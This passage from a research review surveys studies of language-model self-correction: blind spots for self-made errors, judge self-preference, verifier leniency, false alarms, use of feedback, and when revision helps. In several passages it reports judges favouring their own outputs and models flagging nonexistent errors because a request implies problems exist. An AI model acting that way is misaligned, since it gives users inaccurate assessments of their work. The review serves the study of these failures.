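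The self-feedback loop prompts the model to check its draft by asking for a critique in a separate call. If a program pastes the draft into that request, the model is in the easier of the two conditions Tsui tested. So the result is a problem for the premise mainly when a model is still writing. If the draft stays in the conversation as the model's earlier reply and the user then asks for a critique, the case falls between the two conditions.

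Tsui also tested the models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a draft into the user's message therefore exposes only a few of the faults a model missed. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, or the mistakes may have looked just as plausible the second time.

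Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%.

Tsui thinks the cause is that ordinary instruction-tuning data rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. In five such collections, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two reduced its blind spot by 76%. But every text in these tests contained an error, so the tests can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

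Reasoning training also seems to help models find errors in finished work. When von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave newer models the error-finding test by Tyen and colleagues, they named the first wrong step correctly this often:

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
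| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better than GPT-4 on every task. The comparison between the two Qwen models is fairer because they are the same size. In that comparison, reasoning helped a lot on three tasks and hardly at all on the other two. However, all the mistakes came from PaLM 2, and a weak model's mistakes are easier to spot than a strong model's, so the test doesn't show that o3 would find its own mistakes.

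### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own text over equally good text by others. A critic with this bias would overlook faults in its own text that it could find in text by others. The bias is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check. They measured how often a judge passed answers on criteria that those answers had failed. They then divided the judge's error rate for its own answers by its error rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

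On IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as "no commas", 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of these were only slightly above 1 and only two were statistically significant. On code, the ratio was 6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts right, so it probably passed very little faulty code by other models. Even a modest rate of passing its own faulty code would then produce a huge ratio.

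A model may also approve its own faulty code because it finds the problem hard, not because it wrote the code. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. On questions where a judge model had given the worse of two answers, they measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with an equally poor one from a different model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

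In repeats of four earlier studies, the judges' general uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias. For example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers to general requests 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior answers. The rest of the bias may still matter, especially in larger models. On the same requests, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no self-preference by this measure. In larger Qwen 2.5 models, the gap was 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Pombal and colleagues say that their result also holds after controlling for difficulty.

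Hiding the author's name will probably not stop a model from missing faults in its own draft, because its bias does not seem to depend on knowing who wrote the text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. The study concludes that a judge has an affinity for its own kind of output. A fresh copy of the model, with no record of having written the draft, would presumably have the same affinity.

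A model that prefers its own outputs when judging is not necessarily reluctant to revise them. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four mid-tier models write drafts for IFEval. They kept 85 drafts that broke an instruction, each with a small edit that fixed the problem. An automatic checker confirmed both the fault and the fix, so neither depended on a model's opinion. They then had a model accept or reject each edit. This was either the model that had written the draft, still in the same conversation, or a model from another family that saw only the task and the draft.

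The writers rejected 15.3% of these good edits and the outsiders 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writers to 2.7 points more, so there was no sign that models are more likely to reject good edits to their own drafts. When writers rejected an edit, they nearly always gave a reason other than preferring the original. For instance, one edit was rejected because it added a required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme.

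This comparison is less convincing because the outsiders rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, depending on whose drafts they were reviewing, while the writers always rejected about 15%. An unusually strict outsider could hide some self-preference in the writer. Comparing the writer with a fresh copy of the same model would have better isolated the effect of having written the draft. Explicit instructions also leave little room for taste, and Pombal and colleagues had found only slight self-preference on the same test. The models also received a finished correction, so they did not have to find the fault themselves.

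### Leniency after an earlier correction

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three open models on mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so any error the models reported was a false alarm. The models raised fewer false alarms when the conversation already contained a finished exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution than when it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. The drop was between 2.8 and 11.5 points and appeared with all five wordings of the request. This finding is narrower than the claim in an August 2026 news report on the study that models review others' work more leniently after correcting their own.

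The earlier solutions came from a test collection, though, so the models had not corrected their own work. For two of the three models, it made little difference whether the conversation presented the earlier check and repair as the model's own or as another model's. The effect was also absent in two Gemma models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded because their false alarms did not change with the wording, and one of these models became slightly stricter.

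Calling the models "more lenient" also makes the change sound worse than it was. With an earlier exchange, the share of wrong solutions they caught fell by at most 1.6 percentage points compared with having none. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of the false alarms that Ministral 3 14B had raised without an earlier exchange and judged 41 of them simply wrong, so the leniency mostly removed unfounded objections.

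### Finding faults because someone asked

Without an earlier exchange, Qwen3.6-27B reported an error in 18.5% of the correct solutions, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.2%, and Ministral in 69.1%. In one case, Ministral's feedback confirmed that 5 trees × 6 lemons × 10 years is 300, but flagged the step because "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent".

The request itself probably causes some of these objections. "Find the problems in this answer" implies that there are problems, and replying that there are none can look like a refusal to do the work. A model trained to do what users ask can therefore report a problem that doesn't exist, as GPT-3.5 did when it marked the correct daily cost of yogurt as an error.

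Experiments that varied the prompt's wording support this explanation, though not for every model. A very strict instruction raised Qwen3.6-35B's false alarms by 12.3 points, and restating the request raised them by 6.8. A very lenient instruction lowered Ministral's by 13.9 points but had no clear effect on Qwen3.6-35B. None of these changes had much effect on the Gemma models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also cite work by Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen, who found that models misjudge correct code more often when the prompt requires explanations and fixes.

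Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a critic's skill from its strictness. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the critic flags and F the share of right answers that it flags. Let z convert a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so that z(50%) = 0. Then

skill: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

strictness threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

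A critic with a lower c flags more solutions, both correct and wrong. Ministral flagged 96.9% of wrong solutions, compared with 90.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, because it flagged most of the solutions it read. Counting only the errors caught therefore favors Ministral, even though Qwen is better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones, with a d′ of about 2.2 compared with about 1.4 for Ministral.

In these terms, the earlier repair exchange changed the threshold but had no detectable effect on skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same pattern when reviewers saw more of the process that produced the work. They caught errors as often as before, but rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. Some models were unaffected. The errors in this test were also plainly visible, so the result may not hold for hidden ones. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, its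 repairs and harms both increased, which also looks like a change of threshold.

Telling a model that it will have to make the repair doesn't help either. When such a statement detectably changed the Qwen models' skill, the change was always for the worse. Qwen3.6-27B also raised false alarms about three points more often when told it would repair the solution only if it found an error than when told it would repair the solution regardless.

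Checking in more detail produces more false alarms too. Tyen and colleagues compared asking for the first mistake in a whole solution with asking about every step separately. With the step-by-step method, models were considerably worse at recognising solutions that had no mistakes. The likely reason is that each question is another chance to object. If a critic wrongly flags a correct step with probability f, and its errors are independent, it flags at least one of n correct steps with probability

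1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 5%, that is 40% for a solution of ten steps and 64% for one of twenty.

False alarms also matter more as drafts improve. If a share a of the drafts is right, the share of all flags that are false is

aF / [aF + (1 − a)H].

About 17% of Qwen3.6-27B's flags would be false if half the drafts were right, but 65% would be false if nine in ten were right. In the second case, a reviser that acted on every flag would mostly revise answers that needed no change.

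Letting the critic reason before it answered reduced false alarms from 18.5% to 6.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 23.2% to 5.9% for Qwen3.6-35B, though the models wrote about 18 times as much text.

### Correct feedback that does not lead to a correct revision

A reviser that ignores critiques can protect good answers from a bad critic, so a low harm rate doesn't show that the critic is accurate. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer in the study, but also rejected 18 of the answers that were already right (35%). In 15 of these cases the revision repeated the correct answer, and in the other three it changed the answer to a wrong one. If the model had followed every false rejection, its accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

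The same model also failed to act on many justified rejections. Its self-reviews produced one useful repair for every 6.6 rejections and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family produced one for every 2.3 rejections and was the only reviewer whose feedback significantly improved accuracy.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can use feedback when it was as good as the researchers could make it. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, answered questions on nine tasks. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained what was wrong, using the right answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter kept the right answer out of the feedback. The models had up to ten attempts at each question.

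The explanations did help. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the correct feedback. On AIME, even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short.

Jiang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude still got wrong. On the four tasks they analysed, between 62.8% and 100% of these failures followed clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. The 100% figures are based on a small number of failures, because AIME has only 30 questions and Claude had solved many of them.

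Some of the failures the paper calls "feedback resistance" may be due to inability, not the stubbornness that the term suggests. One task used an invented form of multiplication, and no model got more than 20% of the problems right after ten attempts. A model can correctly interpret feedback that its third step is wrong and still be unable to do the arithmetic.

Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not improve less, and neither the popularity of a subject nor the number of steps in a problem explained the failures. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped somewhat, so part of the problem was that models repeated themselves. Gu and colleagues found a similar tendency in models that could see their earlier solutions.

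Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, compared the importance of giving and using feedback by pairing 13 open models in every combination. One model, the student, tried to solve a problem, and the other, the teacher, commented on each failed attempt without seeing the right answer. A program checked every attempt and ended the exchange once one was correct. These are the shares of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over students:

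| Task | Retrying without feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Visual grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Self-feedback scored about one to nine points higher than plain retrying. On programming and grid puzzles, the teacher also saw structured reports on how the attempt had failed, so some of those gains may come from outside information. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because they use the best of a dozen or so teachers for each student, and which teacher came out best is partly luck.

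Cupiał and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in improvement each role explained. The choice of student explained 77% to 97% of it, depending on the task, and the choice of teacher only 1% to 12%. They conclude that the main limit on improvement is the student's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct attempt.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the figures. The students ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and a very small model will fail at olympiad mathematics whatever feedback it gets, so some of the variation between students must reflect general problem-solving ability. But the ability to solve problems and the ability to use feedback were partly separate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did better than Gemma 4 31B on first attempts at three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and ended up ahead.

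Better problem solvers were also not always better teachers. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers for the same student, the teacher that was worse at solving the problems was more helpful in 29% to 41% of cases.

### Why studies blame different steps

Tyen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models can correct errors but can't find them. But even when PaLM 2 was given the location of its mistake, it left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected on every task. That makes "can correct" a generous description, and the result could also support the view that revision is the bottleneck.

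They also simulated critics that found the right step only some of the time. On most tasks, once the critic was right about 60% to 70% of the time, the share of wrong answers repaired exceeded the share of right answers harmed. Because the two shares are about equal at that threshold, accuracy improves there only if no more than about half the drafts are right. PaLM 2 was far below the threshold when prompted to find mistakes. A smaller model, trained on mistakes from the other tasks, did better on four of the five tasks but also fell short of it. On the same five tasks, o3 now finds between 64% and 92% of the mistakes, so locating errors may no longer be the best models' main difficulty on these tasks.

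Li found that hints about an error's location could make models worse at repairing it. With a hint, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper's abstract says that hints hurt all the models, but its results show DeepSeek improving from 5 repairs out of 30 to 8, a change that could easily be chance with so few errors. The hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess points the model to a correct step. The result therefore doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who gave PaLM 2 the true location.

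Li also reports that weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems but repaired only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and Haiku solved 66% and 70% and repaired more than a quarter of theirs. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. When the models classified their own errors, GPT-3.5 labelled 62% of its errors as calculation slips, compared with 22% for DeepSeek. These labels depend on how well the models understood their own errors, and DeepSeek's repair rate is again based on 30 cases.

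The pattern could arise even if neither model had any skill at self-correction. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each attempt the same 500 problems, 25 of which are too hard for both. On the other 475, the strong model makes random slips 1% of the time and the weak one 20%. The strong model then makes about 30 errors, including 5 slips, and the weak one makes 120, including 95 slips. If each model simply retries the problems it got wrong, the strong one corrects about 16% of its errors and the weak one about 63%. A fair comparison of their ability to correct errors would give both models the same errors.

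The experiments also differed in what the reviser had to work with:

| Study | Information about the error | Wrong attempt still in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | True location of the first mistake | No, the model restarted just before the mistake |
| Li | The model's own guess at the location | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Explanation by a model that had seen the answer | Yes, with all earlier attempts |
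| Cupiał and colleagues | Explanation by a model that usually had not seen the answer | Yes, usually only the latest attempt |

Leaving the wrong attempt in the prompt probably makes revision harder. In İşcan's experiment, small programming models did much worse when they could see their failed program than when they started over. In the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, PaLM 2 no longer saw the faulty step and never had to act on a critique, so we can learn little from the result about how well models act on critiques.

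The choice of experiment also determines which step can look like the bottleneck. For a critique to lead to a repair, the critic has to notice the fault (with probability n), diagnose it correctly once it has noticed (d), and the reviser has to use the diagnosis successfully (u). Leaving aside lucky repairs, the repair rate is

r = n · d · u.

Suppose n is 50%, d is 60% and u is 40%, so the repair rate r is 12%. A perfect critic would raise r to 40%, and a perfect reviser would raise it to 30%. From the result with a perfect critic, one researcher could blame criticism because the repair rate more than tripled, while another could blame revision because 60% of the errors remained.

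Jiang and colleagues set n to 1 and brought d close to 1, so revision was the main step that could fail. In *Self-Refine*, where models wrote their own critiques, nearly all failures came from bad critiques.

The best way to find the bottleneck for a task is to improve one step and leave the others unchanged. Cupiał and colleagues did this with four Gemma models by giving the teachers the right answer. On language puzzles, the share solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, so the teachers' diagnoses had been limiting the students. On programming, where the teachers already saw test results, giving them a correct program made almost no difference.

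## Which tasks and models benefit

Finding out which step of a loop fails takes an experiment, but most users only need to know whether a revision is worth asking for. That might depend on the task, the model, or the model's confidence in its draft. Two studies from 2026 looked for such patterns across many tasks and models.

### Logic puzzles, hard questions and word games

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Elroy Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks. They picked tasks where a second look could help for different reasons, such as letting the model check an answer against explicit rules, rethink a hard problem, or weigh alternatives.

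- SAT asks for true or false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula.
- BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) contains 23 kinds of problem, some of them multiple-choice.
- HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has expert-level questions, of which they used only multiple-choice ones without images.
- In Wordle and Hangman, the model has to find a hidden word in a limited number of guesses.
- In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others.

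For SAT and the word games, a single further prompt showed the model its answer and told it to check the rules, then keep or change the answer. BBEH and HLE had a separate critique step. Its prompt told the model not to assume that the answer was right or wrong, and to report only specific errors. These are the scores before and after revision, in percent except for Wordle (where the maximum is 1) and Codenames (where wrong words cost points):

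| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
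| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

"Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro on SAT, BBEH and Codenames, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the rest, because Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview during the study. Scores rose in 31 of the 35 cases, and 19 of those gains are statistically significant.

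The SAT gains are the largest, and they are about what a perfect check would produce. Suppose a program identified every wrong assignment and the model made one new attempt at each of those formulas. If all the formulas were equally hard, Haiku would reach 94.1%, compared with its actual 93.6%. Mistral would reach 57.3%, less than its actual 65.0%, and the other three models would be within three points of their actual scores. So the models were probably checking assignments almost perfectly. But a few lines of code can do the same check, so a user hardly needs a model's feedback on SAT.

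Revision also did little damage on SAT, where at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong. On BBEH and HLE, the figure was as high as 13.25%. These are shares of all answers, so they understate the harm when few drafts are right. On HLE, Haiku's revisions made 8.5% of all answers go from right to wrong, but only 11% of its drafts were right, so it spoiled 77% of its right drafts. It corrected 12% of its wrong ones. If Haiku had ignored its drafts and answered again with the same 11% accuracy, it would have spoiled 89% of the right drafts and corrected 11% of the wrong ones, so its revisions were only slightly better than new guesses.

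Stav and colleagues then asked whether they could predict the gains on BBEH's 23 subtasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each subtask on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain correlated at 0.65 with ease of checking and at 0.54 with the amount of reasoning needed. Scores rose by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and 12.7 on calculations with times and dates, but fell by 4.3 points on recommending films and 3.4 on recognising sarcasm.

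This evidence is useful but less precise than the correlations suggest. With only 23 subtasks, the true correlation with ease of checking could be anywhere from about 0.3 to above 0.8. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the measured correlation was 0.13, perhaps because its gains were so small. The ratings are also the opinions of two language models, which largely agreed with each other. They rated "zebra puzzles", where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, below average for ease of checking, yet those puzzles had the largest gain, 16.2 points.

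A more serious limitation is that the study has no baseline with equal computation. The revised answers took two or three model calls and the drafts took one, so several independent attempts might have done as well. Another important difference is that the SAT revision prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. Stav and colleagues made sure that the later prompts added no information about the task, but they could have put the checking procedure in the first prompt too.

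In Codenames, where a clue has no definite fault to find, Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell. This suggests it was treating the request to reconsider as a request for something different. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved, so a high revision rate is a warning sign but doesn't prove that revision is doing harm.

### Never, always or sometimes revising

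Zhang compared three policies for 29 open-weight models: keeping every draft, revising every draft, and revising selectively. The tests were BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which requires judging whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. For the selective policy, a small classifier predicted whether revision would help each draft, based on the model's confidence, the draft's length and whether the answer was in the right format.

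Revising everything lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Selective revision sometimes helped a lot and sometimes threw away most of the benefit:

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
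| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Revision accounted for almost all of Llama's 25.5-point gain, and the classifier added only 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, selection turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. On Corr2Cause, the classifier apparently blocked nearly all of Qwen3-Coder's useful revisions.

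Zhang also tried choosing one of the three policies for each model and test. The chosen policy did worse than never revising in 10 of 82 cases. This result may overstate how well the method works, because Zhang could not confirm that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been fitted to.

Some of the figures probably measure formatting more than reasoning. Devstral, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, far below what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. Llama's GSM8K drafts scored implausibly low, and so did Qwen2.5-72B's, at 40.9%. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), as its subtitle indicates, is about format repair being mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models.

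### Checks that a model can do and criteria that it knows

How easily an answer can be checked is the best-supported predictor of whether self-feedback helps. It explains the SAT results and fits the pattern across BBEH's subtasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that unaided self-correction is still somewhat useful for explicit constraints. It also found that almost all new systems in 2026 base their critiques on an outside signal, such as running code or retrieving documents. Many of the tasks where self-feedback works best therefore have a more reliable checker available.

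Checking an answer is useful only if the model can identify what to check for. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essay questions from Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. The models could revise each answer up to four times, or stop sooner if they judged the answer good enough.

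Without guidance, pass rates changed by anywhere from a 2.5-point fall to a 2.6-point rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. The researchers then showed two models the checklist after their first answers, without saying how to meet it. Gemini reached 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% after four, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 4.7% to 48.2%.

Both models could evidently improve their answers when given the standard. When Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the checklist, the models fixed most of those points but few of the others, so they were not inferring the remaining requirements.

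This experiment doesn't show that a draft was necessary, because the models saw the checklist only after writing one. A first prompt containing all ten requirements might have done just as well, as it did when Huang and colleagues asked for every concept at the start. Also, an answer that went from meeting four requirements to meeting eight would still count as a failure, so the small changes in pass rate without guidance may hide some real improvement.

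### Low scores and basic competence

A model with poor drafts needs less skill to gain from revision, because it has more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to spoil. However, there is only weak evidence that self-feedback helps most where scores are low. Across the subtasks of BBEH, the correlation between starting accuracy and gain was only 0.05.

Zhang's GSM8K results go against the idea. Revision raised the scores of seven of the 18 models that started below 50%, left two unchanged and lowered nine. Nine of the ten models that started above 50% improved. Most of those ten were reasoning models, and some may have improved simply because revision let them reason for longer. In Zhang's run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first attempts hit the limit on reasoning length before the model had finished.

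A low score can mean that a model made careless mistakes, which it can often fix, or that it can't do the task. Mistral scored close to zero at Wordle, and revision didn't help. In *RefineBench*, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passed only 22.7% of the problems after four rounds of being told which requirements it had missed, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 98.4%.

Small models also tend to write poor advice for themselves. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) had them write hints and then answer again, and accuracy rose by 4.4% on average. The hints were often too general or contradicted themselves. Reasoning models gained no more than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. By contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found an explicit critique step especially useful for weaker models, whose first attempts are less stable. These findings are compatible if a model needs some minimum ability to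 benefit and, above that level, gains more when it makes more careless errors.

Harder tasks raise the minimum capability a model needs to benefit from its own feedback. *ReFlect* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B on long tasks, including fixing software and answering questions about financial reports. Every three steps, the models stopped to go through a checklist about their assumptions, consistency and direction. They wrote more and organised their work better, but their answers were no better. Each combination of model, method and task had only ten problems, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

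### Confidence in the draft

It seems sensible to revise only the answers that a model is unsure of. With repair rate r and harm rate h, the break-even rule for a set of drafts also applies to a single one. Revising a draft that has a probability p of being right raises the expected accuracy when

p < r/(r + h).

With the earlier example's rates of 30% and 10%, the limit is 75%. If spoiling a right answer is three times as bad as leaving a wrong one, h counts three times and the limit drops to 50%.

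This rule assumes that r and h are the same for confident and unconfident drafts, and they probably aren't. Luo and colleagues found that critiques are least accurate on the questions where a model is least certain. So when p is low, both the draft and the revision may well be wrong.

Zhang tested rules that decide when to revise using only the model's confidence, and they helped a little on one of the three tests. On BoolQ, they beat both never revising and always revising in 10 of 17 runs. They did so in 4 of 14 runs on GSM8K and 1 of 15 on Corr2Cause. The median gain over never revising was 0.4 points on BoolQ and close to zero on the other two. Rules based only on the draft's format had a median gain of 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on Corr2Cause, so on those tests bad formatting was a more useful signal than low confidence.

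Confidence rules may still be worthwhile because they reduce the amount of text generated. On BoolQ, they avoided a median of 69% of the text that revising every answer would have produced. The method by Bilal and colleagues saves effort by stopping once a solution repeats. They point out that a repeat shows only that further revision is pointless, and the solution may still be wrong.

### Models that already check their work

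Current reasoning models often write "wait" and correct themselves before they give an answer. By the time they finish a draft, they may have found most of the errors they can find, in which case a separate round of feedback would help little.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions without running them:

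| Writer | Reviewer | Before review | After review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own code, a large improvement for a recent model, while Claude gained nothing. Xiang and colleagues think Claude had already done more checking on its first attempt, which fits the time it took: 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. With its own review, GPT-5.5 took 68 seconds and still scored lower than Claude did without review. Nobody tested whether GPT-5.5 would have done as well by thinking for 68 seconds on its first attempt, so its gain may come from the extra computation alone.

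The last row of the table also shows that a model's skill as a critic depends on whose work it reviews. GPT-5.5 fixed far more of its own programs than it broke, but broke more of Claude's than it fixed. Claude's drafts contained few errors, and GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced a working program with one that failed.

When models review their own answers to short-answer questions, their scores often change very little. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had two models answer and then revise their answers on the MalAlgoQA test. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini's score went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers ended within five questions of their original scores in both mathematics and general knowledge. One of them, Ministral-8B, had correctly answered 22 questions that another model,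 Qwen3-8B, got wrong. It kept all 22 correct answers when it reviewed its own work, but none of them when it was given Qwen's answers instead.

*RefineBench* shows that later rounds can be more superficial than the first. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after its first answer. On a probability problem, it tried several approaches in the first round, but by the third it mostly confirmed that its previous answer was consistent.

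The newest models in these studies did no better on a harder kind of judgement. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 248 decisions from research projects in which a senior researcher had corrected an AI agent's plan. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, read the project's records, chose between the original plan and the corrected one, and then reconsidered twice. Their average accuracy was 39.2% at first, 44.0% after one review and 42.3% after two. People new to the projects scored 73.4% with an AI assistant.

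In the first review, the models corrected 422 errors and introduced 302. Any model that is right less than half the time on a choice between two options will improve by switching at random. If the models had picked the same number of answers to change at random, 724 of 2,480, they would have corrected about 440 errors and introduced about 284. In the second review, they corrected 264 and introduced 305, while random switching would have corrected about 319 and introduced about 250. Across both reviews, the models showed no sign of being able to identify which of their choices were wrong.

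In one case, a small language model scored zero on several programming tests. Claude Opus 5 first chose the plan to try a larger model. On its first review, it questioned whether the scoring program worked, which was the real problem, and switched to the better plan, but it switched back on its second review.

These results exaggerate how unreliable such models are in general. Sun and colleagues kept mostly decisions on which the models' answers had varied, so the models were bound to change their answers often. The project records also contained the original agent's mistaken explanations, and every model did better without the records.

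### Long proofs and many rounds

The strongest case for repeated self-feedback in a current model comes from olympiad mathematics, where a proof takes pages and a single gap can invalidate it. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) had NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra write 128 proofs for each of 30 problems and check each proof up to 64 times. It accepted a proof only if at least 60 verdicts were valid and every valid verdict gave full marks. If no proof passed, it revised its 32 best proofs using its own critiques.

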